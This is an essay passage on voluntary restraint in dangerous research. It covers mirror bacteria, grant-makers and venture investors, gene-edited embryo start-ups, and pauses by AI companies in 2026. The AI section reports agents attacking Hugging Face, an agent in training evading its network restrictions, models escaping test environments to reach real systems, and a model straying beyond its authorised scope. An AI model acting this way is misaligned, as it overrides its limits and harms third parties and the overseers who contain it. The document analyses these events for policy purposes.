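The five think a good line must be impossible to cross without noticing and must mark a difference that matters. They think a limit that allowed gene editing only for "serious" diseases would fail the first test, because people would keep broadening what counts as serious. A line at the mirror ribosome does well on both tests. Scientists would know whether they had made one, and because a mirror cell could not live without it, other work on mirror molecules could continue. They don't insist on this line, and they want scientists and the public to reassess it as knowledge accumulates.

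Participants at the National Academies workshop disagreed about how dangerous a mirror ribosome would be. Andrew Ellington thought it might be a red line because it could open a route to self-replication, while Joel Schneider said significant technical hurdles might still remain. A mirror ribosome is the clearest place to stop, but it would also be one of the most useful products of the work leading up to mirror bacteria.

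| Proposed line | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Furthest from the danger | Blocks useful research on ordinary biology |
| Review the rules once someone assembles an ordinary living cell | Costs little until then | Relies on a long gap afterwards |
| Stop before a mirror ribosome | Easy to tell if someone crosses it | Gives up a faster way to develop drugs |
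| Stop before a complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Leaves most mirror chemistry alone | People may disagree about what counts as complete |
| Allow only mirror cells that cannot reproduce | Anyone can understand it | Gives researchers little reason to stop there |

Devaraj and colleagues are encouraged by the line between editing a patient's own cells and making heritable changes, which they say has held for 50 years. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed it when he implanted edited embryos in women. That did not end the norm or endanger everybody. But a single release of a mirror bacterium might endanger everybody, so the near-complete compliance that would count as success in gene editing could be inadequate here.

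Charo advised defining the work precisely and saying what would end a halt. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on human gene editing called for a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", without saying what would count as one. She considers that a prohibition in disguise. For mirror organisms, an indefinite prohibition seems acceptable because so little would be lost. A halt on the mirror ribosome would sacrifice much more, so it needs a review date and a list of the findings that would justify lifting it. Studies of how immune systems respond to harmless mirror molecules could supply some of those findings without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

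### Why the halt might hold, and what could break it

Conditions for restraint are unusually good. Only a few groups have the relevant skills, and some of their leaders asked for the halt. No company has a mirror organism close to market, and most of the expected benefits do not require one. There is also time to agree on rules. In Think Global Health, two people who co-wrote the article give estimates of 10 to 30 years before the technology exists.

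A researcher who believes the warning also has a selfish reason to hold back, because a mirror bacterium might kill its makers along with everyone else. In Conitzer's stag hunt, if the shared harm *r* is 1,000 times the gain from going ahead, holding back is best unless a rival is more than 99.9% likely to go ahead, so trust between laboratories would hardly matter.

But this reasoning affects only people who believe the warning. Someone who thinks immune systems would cope sees little danger and a chance at a famous scientific first. A single release could cause the harm, so one such person is enough. If each group able to make a mirror organism had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that at least one did so within 20 years would be about 10% with five groups and 63% with fifty, even though each group was equally cautious in both cases.

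More groups could become able to create mirror bacteria without anyone breaking a rule. The UN board expects continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would widen the range of people who might attempt it. Some of that progress will come from research on ordinary cells. The *Science* article is right that this research should continue, but that work will make the restraint of today's specialists matter less as other people learn to do what only they can do now.

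Commercial pressure could also build gradually. If a company made a mirror ribosome to produce drugs, its investors and staff would have reasons to support the next small step. Each step might look harmless, as it did when Conitzer's tenants moved from small candles to large ones. Devaraj and colleagues worry about this most for the stages just short of a living cell, when scientists or companies that had already invested might be hard to stop.

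Someone who wanted to cause harm would be even harder to restrain, because scientific norms and funders' refusals might not deter them. The *Science* article suggests considering a system to monitor purchases of specialised mirror ingredients, which could be a choke point while few suppliers make them. Monitoring would become less useful if mirror drugs became common, because a suspicious order would look much like an ordinary one.

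In the most recent proposal, from November 2026, researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham described how polarised light might reveal mirror organisms in a sample (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). They have not yet tested the method, though they could try parts of it on ordinary cells without making anything dangerous. A working test might help to contain an early outbreak, but it would detect a mirror organism only after somebody had made one. To catch a holdout sooner, inspectors would need to look for earlier steps in the work, which would first require researchers to agree on where research must stop.

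## The record of funders: grants, venture capital and embryo editing

Dangerous research costs money, so funders often learn of a plan before there is anything to inspect. Public grant-makers have used this position to enforce restraint in biology since the 1970s. Private investors could do the same with the companies they back, but they stand to gain far more than public funders if the research succeeds, and a company that one investor turns down can ask another.

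### How a grant-maker enforces a rule

A grant-maker reads the proposal before the work starts, usually pays in instalments and expects the same applicant back within a few years. It can refuse, suspend or penalise a project without going to court. A funder also loses less by punishing a holdout than rival laboratories would, because it can give the withdrawn money to someone else.

Suppose a forbidden experiment is worth as much to a laboratory as one year's budget, and the penalty is the loss of federal money for five years, the maximum under the US policy of July 2026. A laboratory funded entirely by federal grants does better to obey if it thinks the chance of detection is above 20%. If half its budget comes from elsewhere, that threshold rises to 40%. If four fifths comes from elsewhere, the penalty only equals the gain even when detection is certain, and the penalty has no effect on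 a company without federal money.

Grant-makers also tend to decide by panel. NIH averages its reviewers' scores, so one enthusiast can't get a project funded alone.

A funder can attach conditions only to research it pays for. For three decades Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with a few exceptions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. NIH therefore has few grants in this area to attach conditions to. Universities generally put embryo research through their ethics committees anyway, but the bioethicist Megan Allyse points out that no law requires them to.

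Some embryo researchers have looked to private money. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, said in NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* that she would welcome interest from "technology bros" because NIH doesn't typically support such research.

A public funder may restrain a field more by paying for part of it than by staying out, because researchers then have grants to lose. The funders that refuse to pay for mirror organisms, for example, still support related research by the same scientists. In Britain, the law requires anyone doing research on human embryos to have a licence from the fertility regulator, whoever is paying, so restraint does not depend on funders.

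### What a venture investor can lose

Venture capitalists invest in young private companies in return for ownership, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. They therefore have more to lose by missing a winner than by backing another failure. For example, a hypothetical fund puts $10 million into each of 30 companies. Twenty fail completely, nine return double the investment and one returns sixty times the investment, so the fund turns $300 million into $780 million. If it had turned down the most successful company and kept the $10 million, it would have ended with $190 million, a loss of more than a third.

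A company also needs only one or a few willing investors. If a hundred investors each have an independent 3% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is about 95%, though a panel that averaged their opinions would almost certainly refuse. An investor who says yes is likely to have overrated the company, as in the winner's curse. In dangerous research, most of the harm from that mistake may fall on other people.

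In another hypothetical example, an investor puts $30 million into a company that has a 5% chance of returning $3 billion and a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm to others.

| Outcome | Chance | Investor | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5% | +$2.97 billion | 0 |
| Failure without harm | 94% | −$30 million | 0 |
| Disaster | 1% | −$30 million | −$100 billion |
| Expected value | | +$120 million | −$1 billion |

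The stake is worth $120 million to the investor, but the project has an expected value of −$880 million overall. A disaster costs the investor no more than an ordinary failure, because shareholders generally aren't liable for a company's debts beyond what they put in. The victims could sue the company, but it would have almost nothing to pay them with.

The investment would be unattractive only if the investor had to bear at least 12% of the harm. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect, because the fair price of a policy covering $12 billion of harm would be $120 million, the whole expected profit.

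Precautions are a harder problem, because they can be worth a great deal to other people and still lose the investor money. If spending another $10 million would halve the chance of disaster, other people would gain $500 million on average and the investor would lose $10 million. An investor interested only in the return would tell the company not to spend it.

The example leaves out benefits to the public, and many medicines are worth far more to patients than they earn for the company. If those expected benefits exceeded $880 million, the project would be worth doing. Most start-ups also couldn't do $100 billion of harm, and for them the investor's tolerance of failure is useful. Other private owners have limited liability too, but venture capitalists are distinctive in their willingness to back long shots and in how many of them can each decide to fund a project.

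Venture capital helps restraint in one way, which is that the money runs out and a start-up typically has to raise more every year or two. A company with an 80% chance of finding an investor each time has only about an even chance of getting through three rounds.

### Genentech and guidelines that did not bind it

Herbert Boyer, who had signed the Berg letter, founded Genentech in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a former employee of the venture firm Kleiner & Perkins. Kleiner & Perkins invested the first $100,000. NIH issued its recombinant DNA guidelines a few months later, but they applied only to research that NIH supported, so a company funded by investors could legally ignore them.

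In practice Genentech mostly followed the NIH guidelines. At first it had no laboratory, because Tom Perkins of Kleiner & Perkins wanted to test the idea before paying for one. Genentech hired scientists at UCSF and at City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, to make bacteria produce the hormone somatostatin. Both institutions depended on federal grants and kept to the guidelines. Perkins was trying to limit how much money his firm could lose, but the arrangement also brought the first experiments under NIH's rules.

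Genentech opened its own laboratory in 1978 and said that it would comply voluntarily with the NIH guidelines. That year it beat two university teams to human insulin, partly because of the method it chose. The Harvard team planned to use a gene copied from human tissue and had to take the experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England. Genentech made its gene from chemicals, and the rules for synthetic genes were much looser. Eli Lilly, the drug company that licensed the insulin, later asked NIH for permission to grow the bacteria in larger volumes than the guidelines allowed, although it took no NIH money for the work either.

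Self-interest probably explains much of this. Congress had considered bills in 1977 that would have extended the rules to industry. Genentech also needed drug companies as customers and regulators' approval for its products, and it could have lost both in a scandal. Compliance was also fairly easy, since NIH kept relaxing the guidelines. The case shows that a company outside a funder's reach may restrain itself when it expects legislation, but it is weak evidence about what a company would do if restraint meant giving up its only product.

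Genentech sold shares to the public in October 1980 at $35 each, and the price reached $89 within an hour. Most of the profit on Kleiner & Perkins's first fund came from Genentech and Tandem, a computer maker. Biologists could now see investors as another source of money for their work.

### The norm against edited babies

A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations, whereas edits to the genes of a person already born usually stay with that person. After CRISPR, a much easier way of editing genes, appeared in 2012, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet. In 2017 and 2018 the US National Academies and Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that heritable editing could be acceptable under certain conditions, which for the Academies included more research on safety. Anyone impatient could therefore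 decide that the conditions were close enough to being met.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Greely (2019) criticized the experiment for its "gross imbalance of risks and benefits", highly questionable consent and breach of a strong global consensus. Chinese investigators said that He had raised the money for the project himself and evaded oversight. Private funding had let him avoid a grant-maker's questions. A Chinese court later disclosed a third birth, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000.

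Nobody was known to have produced another edited baby by mid-2025, when the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, reviewed the field in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. He Jiankui's punishment may have deterred others, but the technique was also unsafe and difficult, so it is hard to say how much the norm achieved. The medical risk falls mainly on the edited child and any descendants, so each further refusal still protects someone from harm.

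The law supports the norm in many places. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that the law in 70 countries treats heritable editing as too dangerous. In the United States, Congress has for about a decade attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains that the rider stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which makes doing so effectively illegal. Unlike a grant condition, the rider applies to private companies, but Congress has to renew it every year and it does not apply outside the United States.

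### Three start-ups and a call for ten years

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Tim Hunt, who heads one of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, described heritable editing as "a terrible solution in search of a problem". Many of the organisations' members sell or develop treatments for people already born, so a scandal over edited babies could hurt them, and cheap embryo editing might one day compete with them. They also know the technical risks better than most. Whatever their motives, it is unusual for an industry to ask for a limit on part of its own technology.

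The organisations thought it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new ways of having children, partly so that investors could talk to companies. Undark reports that Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told the audience that with good funding someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. That month, Amato thought the technology was three to five years from being ready. Investors are most likely to back the person with the shortest estimate, because that person promises the earliest return.

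Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, was looking for money, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). The Center for Genetics and Society cites Bloomberg's reporting that the company might begin human trials in Honduras, beyond the reach of American rules, in 2026 or 2027. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, said on a podcast that preventing sickness was not enough and that he wanted to make people's lives better. The company closed in late 2025. Denecke later said it had raised some money but couldn't raise more because few venture investors understood the technology or how it would make a profit, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report.

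Manhattan Genomics launched publicly in August 2025 under the name Manhattan Project. Its co-founder Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had briefly been married to He Jiankui, told NPR that He had no part in the company and that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". The company had broken up by March 2026, after Tie and her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, disagreed about where to operate. Tie says she returned the investors' money.

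She announced a successor, Origin Genomics, that same month. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from Origin's New York laboratory, which stores embryos from couples with inherited diseases and tests gene editors on stem cells taken from the embryos. One couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, donated three embryos and invested in the company. Nicole has a hereditary condition that causes bowel cancer, and Asaf works at a venture capital firm. Unlike the investor in the invented example, investors who hope to become patients would bear some of the harm if the method failed, but they may also want it sooner than a disinterested person would.

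Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised the most money for embryo editing. Lucas Harrington, a gene-editing scientist, announced the company on 30 October 2025 with nearly $30 million in funding, the largest known investment in the technology according to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Its backers include OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Harrington had also co-founded a venture firm, SciFounders, which was considering that summer whether to start an embryo-editing company.

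Preventive says it will not begin human trials until research shows that editing is safe. *This startup wants to edit embryos* (Sharma, 2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was considering places such as the United Arab Emirates, where the law allows such research. Katherine Long, a *Journal* reporter, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that executives had privately described an interested couple with a genetic disease. Harrington called that inaccurate.

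Two of the three companies had closed within months of attracting attention, and neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. By the founders' accounts, one ran out of money and the other closed after a quarrel, so the closures should not be credited to the scientists' norm. The norm may have contributed to the first closure by making investors nervous, but Tie was able to start again almost at once.

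### Whether funded research keeps out the reckless

Harrington defends Preventive partly by pointing to the risk from less careful groups. In the launch post, quoted in Louisa Ghevaert Associates' *Preimplantation embryo gene editing* (2025), he wrote that weak oversight and limited expert involvement allow "fringe groups to take dangerous shortcuts" that could harm patients and hold back responsible research. A well-funded company with serious scientists would presumably do the safety work properly and give patients a reason to wait.

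This resembles the reasoning in Tan's model, where a country deploys first because it trusts itself more than its rival. The reasoning could be right. Preventive might hire the few people who know how to do the work, and if its studies found serious damage, the results could discourage clinics and customers. The company has promised to publish all its findings, which would help most if they showed harm.

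Good findings might have the opposite effect. A clinic that skips the follow-up can use a method published by a careful laboratory, and that laboratory's evidence of safety can help sell a less careful version elsewhere. R. Alta Charo, the law professor who warned about open-ended moratoria, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise the international summits on human genome editing, worries that Origin could make the mistake that sets the field back. He is open to embryo editing if it proves safe, but he objects to these companies and their pace.

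The recent record gives the argument little support. Bootstrap Bio, with its reported plan for Honduras, resembled the groups Harrington warned about, and it closed soon after Preventive's launch. Denecke blamed a general shortage of investors who understood the field. Preventive may have attracted investors who might otherwise have backed Bootstrap Bio, but nobody has produced evidence that Preventive's existence caused the closure.

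Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the medical purpose as well, because couples at risk can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose an embryo without the mutation. If each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease, the chance that four embryos all have it is only 0.4%. The argument is weaker for a couple like the Ezras. On average, half their embryos would carry Nicole's mutation, and if they produce only two, the chance that both carry it is 25%. Amato is thinking of older women with few embryos when she says wider use might be reasonable once editing is safe. However, doctors usually have to edit an embryo before anyone can test it, so they might have to edit healthy embryos too.

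Embryo editing may offer investors few customers. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would almost certainly pass a disorder to every embryo. The start-ups have talked of an eventual cost of about $5,000. At that price, a dozen births a year would bring in $60,000, and Preventive would need about 500 years to take in the $30 million it has raised. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, but many probably could not pay.

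If a tenth of the families behind the 96,000 American IVF births in 2023 paid $5,000 each, they would bring in $48 million a year. The most easily defended use is therefore far too small to produce a venture return, which gives the company a financial reason to find wider uses. Berry asserted on a slide in Berkeley that heritable editing is "only for enhancement". Urnov suspects that the companies' real aim is "baby improvement", though Tie denies this of Origin. Preventive is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit, but its investors still own the shares.

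### The Columbia embryos

In 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with a newer technique, base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The team did not intend to start a pregnancy. The embryos showed no large chromosomal damage, but most were mosaics of edited and unedited cells, and embryos stopped developing with one of the two methods used to deliver the editor. Egli's team wrote that clinical use would be premature.

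The money came from a Czech research institute, an American stem cell foundation, a Korean fund and Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos, so the conditions on American federal grants did not apply. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories. She said that the team might have broken it and that this "opens the floodgates". Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, was less alarmed and would not call the work a breakthrough. Chinese researchers have used base editing in embryos since 2017.

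Scientists seem to disagree about what their agreement covered. Everyone could see that He Jiankui had crossed the line by starting a pregnancy, but the limit on laboratory work was unwritten, so Egli could think he had respected it. Egli is also cautious about the study's implications, because the toxicity he found would be unacceptable in an embryo with no disease to treat. Others were encouraged by the study and by a second base-editing study, which Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge published in June. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years ago she had thought editing embryos was a non-starter, and that this work restored the possibility.

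Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, is now paying for more of this research at Columbia and hopes to sell editing eventually. It already charges $9,999 for screening and works with more than 165 clinics. Because screening is legal and provides revenue and customers, Nucleus can wait for the science to develop, which Bootstrap could not do.

Patents offer one way to restrain a company that takes no public money. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and the related method prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for heritable changes. Universities don't need a licence for their own research, so the ban would not have stopped the Columbia study, but it could stop an American company from selling the result. Patents expire, and they apply only in countries where the owner holds one. Origin is also testing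 its own editors, some designed with the help of AI.

### Venture money and new AI companies

Venture capital has let people who left large AI laboratories, some of them over safety, set up new ones. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and raised $124 million in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

| Company | Founders' background | Money raised by early 2026 | Investors include |
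|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, Apple | About $3 billion | Greenoaks, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | About $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Google | About $335 million | Lightspeed, Sequoia |

Ricursive uses AI to design computer chips, which could then train better AI. Conitzer lists it among the companies pursuing self-improving AI, along with Mirendil, Discovery Loop and a separate company called Recursive, which promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website. Researchers who think this work should stop are unlikely to join these companies, but the companies need only a few dozen people who disagree.

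These sums are large for young companies but small for the industry. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the three companies in the table had together raised the equivalent of three weeks of that spending. The comparison is rough because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and cloud business. Even if every venture investor refused to fund self-improving AI, the companies best able to build it could continue with their own revenue.

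A small company matters more if one project is enough to cause the harm. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, but the model was poor, which he attributes to scale. This may be reassuring about ordinary users, but he also thinks a few important improvements in algorithms might be enough for an AI with far greater resources to build a more capable successor. A start-up with several hundred million dollars has more resources than an ordinary user and fewer than Alphabet, and nobody knows how much computing power the decisive step would take.

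### Investors who asked for caution

Will Harborne of LongGame Ventures said that ethical problems made his firm unwilling to invest in embryo editing in the near term, according to 凤凰网. Michelle Lynn Hall, who co-founded the life science fund Entrée Bio, would like to see "a more liberal approach", according to a comment reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A company that Harborne turns down can therefore seek money from Hall.

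The clearest case in AI is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's 2021 fundraising and has long paid for research on AI risk. He signed the March 2023 pause letter, but Anthropic did not pause, so even a leading early investor's public request had no visible effect. In November 2023 about 35 venture firms signed voluntary commitments, organised by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs, to encourage responsible practices in the AI companies they fund. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them and did not require firms to turn down any investment.

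Safe Superintelligence is unusual because it told investors that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Since the investors agreed to wait, the company is free from the pressure to release products early. But they are still funding the technology that worries people, so their investment is evidence of patience more than caution.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The episode suggests that directors who wanted to make a safety decision would have to take investors into account. It doesn't show investors overruling such a decision, because the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not cited a particular danger.

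The public record probably understates how often investors decline on ethical grounds. A firm that does so has little reason to announce it, and may tell the founder only that the market looks too small. These refusals can slow a company, as the shortage of willing investors did for Bootstrap, but they stop it only if nobody else funds it.

Venture investors, like grant-makers, can attach conditions to their money. They often release it in stages as a company meets technical targets, and they could make an independent safety test one of those targets. But a founder with several offers would have a reason to choose an investor who did not require the test. Investors could keep the requirement more easily if all of them had to include it, or if a company could not get insurance without passing the test.

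## The record of AI laboratories, and how far the biological cases apply

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a version about a twelfth of its size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. This restraint was unusual, since AI researchers normally published their models at that time. OpenAI gave up little by withholding the full model, because it had nothing on sale.

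OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had already published their own model of the same size as the full one, built from OpenAI's description with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's restraint had delayed the public release of a model that size by roughly six months.

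Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had planned to publish a copy that July. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and wrote that a habit of caution would be worth having once models became more dangerous. Persuading him was not enough, because any other holdout could still publish a copy. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests that the delay prevented little harm. The episode did not show whether six months would have been enough to prepare for a dangerous model.

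### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in September 2023, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. This promise hardly depended on what competitors did.

The company dropped that promise in February 2026, a change the newsletter Transformer covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic gave a reason close to the replacement argument, that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

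The new condition makes some sense for one company, but if every company adopted it, it would fail when it was most needed. If three companies were equally advanced, none would have a lead, so none would pause, even if all three thought the next model too dangerous.

The revision also shows how little a company's own policy binds it. Anthropic wrote the pledge and could rewrite it, risking only its reputation. Unlike the signatories of the Berg letter, the company did not need its peers' approval for funding.

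Anthropic later committed to slowing down if every rival did the same. The software blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That prediction is fair if every rival really must join. A pledge that took effect once the two or three leading companies had joined would be harder to dismiss.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had then paused some of its training. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

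*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives more detail. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Altman still expected to launch new models soon, but said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI also monitored its systems more closely, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The extra computing is still needed after a pause ends, so it may be a better sign of commitment than the two-week pause.

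A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. By 25 September OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal use in which they could operate other software. ChatGPT remained available to customers. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The halt therefore lasted at most eleven days.

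In September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had escaped a badly configured test environment and reached real systems. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

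Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to the passage of his announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

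| Company and month | What it held back | What prompted this | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, its largest run for longer | Attack on Hugging Face | Product launches, smaller runs |
| Anthropic, August | Non-essential training | Three escapes during tests | Its public products |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent's escape from its network limits | ChatGPT and services for developers |
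| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Bad results in its own tests | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining for at least six weeks, general release of new frontier models | No incident, by its own account | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing models |

### Restraint after an accident and restraint for other people's sake

A company whose agents have just attacked another business has selfish reasons to pause. It could face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke a government into regulating it, and another attack would make all of these worse. A company that cared only about itself might therefore pause too, so the first four entries in the table are weak evidence of concern for the common good. The pauses did make other people safer, because each company's escaped agents add to the danger and a pause removes that company's share.

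OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, blurs this distinction. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They cited the pause as an example of a safety decision made without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, but did not mention the escape that had prompted it.

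Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for restraint on others' behalf, though the motives look mixed, because better protection for model weights also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, as one of the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, before presenting it in November as leadership on safety.

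The blog's main complaint is that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This seems right. Because shareholders can sue over a prospectus, the claim is fairly good evidence there, though it would be poor evidence in a chief executive's essay.

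In August, commenters whom 刘 quotes raised a similar doubt about OpenAI. They wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. From outside the company, a pause for safety would look the same as a pause because a run was going badly.

Investors had heard that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. If the next model would raise sales by a fifth, a figure assumed here for illustration, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $1.5 billion. That is a large sum, but far less than the company would lose if a rival took first place for good.

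Shareholders did not seem alarmed. The share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to the news. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches points out, so nobody can say how much of the rise reflected approval.

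RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was making several sacrifices besides the delay, such as moving researchers from improving the models to safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already changed teams and more than 100 other employees were following them. However, the company had released upgraded versions of its two best models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions the pressure to keep to the company's values while managing Wall Street's expectations.

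### The call to slow down and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

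He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this let outsiders watch the company but did not slow it down.

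The promise was still substantial. Evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unflattering.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and made no commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position suggests that a company can be cautious about its own product and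 still oppose a common limit.

Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. That suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while still restricting China's access to advanced chips. The US government did later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in late September Anthropic and several competitors signed a voluntary agreement with Trump to police themselves.

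OpenAI's matching pledge is the best evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies soon take an interest in a safety practice when recruits turn them down and tell them it was the reason they chose Anthropic. He admits that this method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

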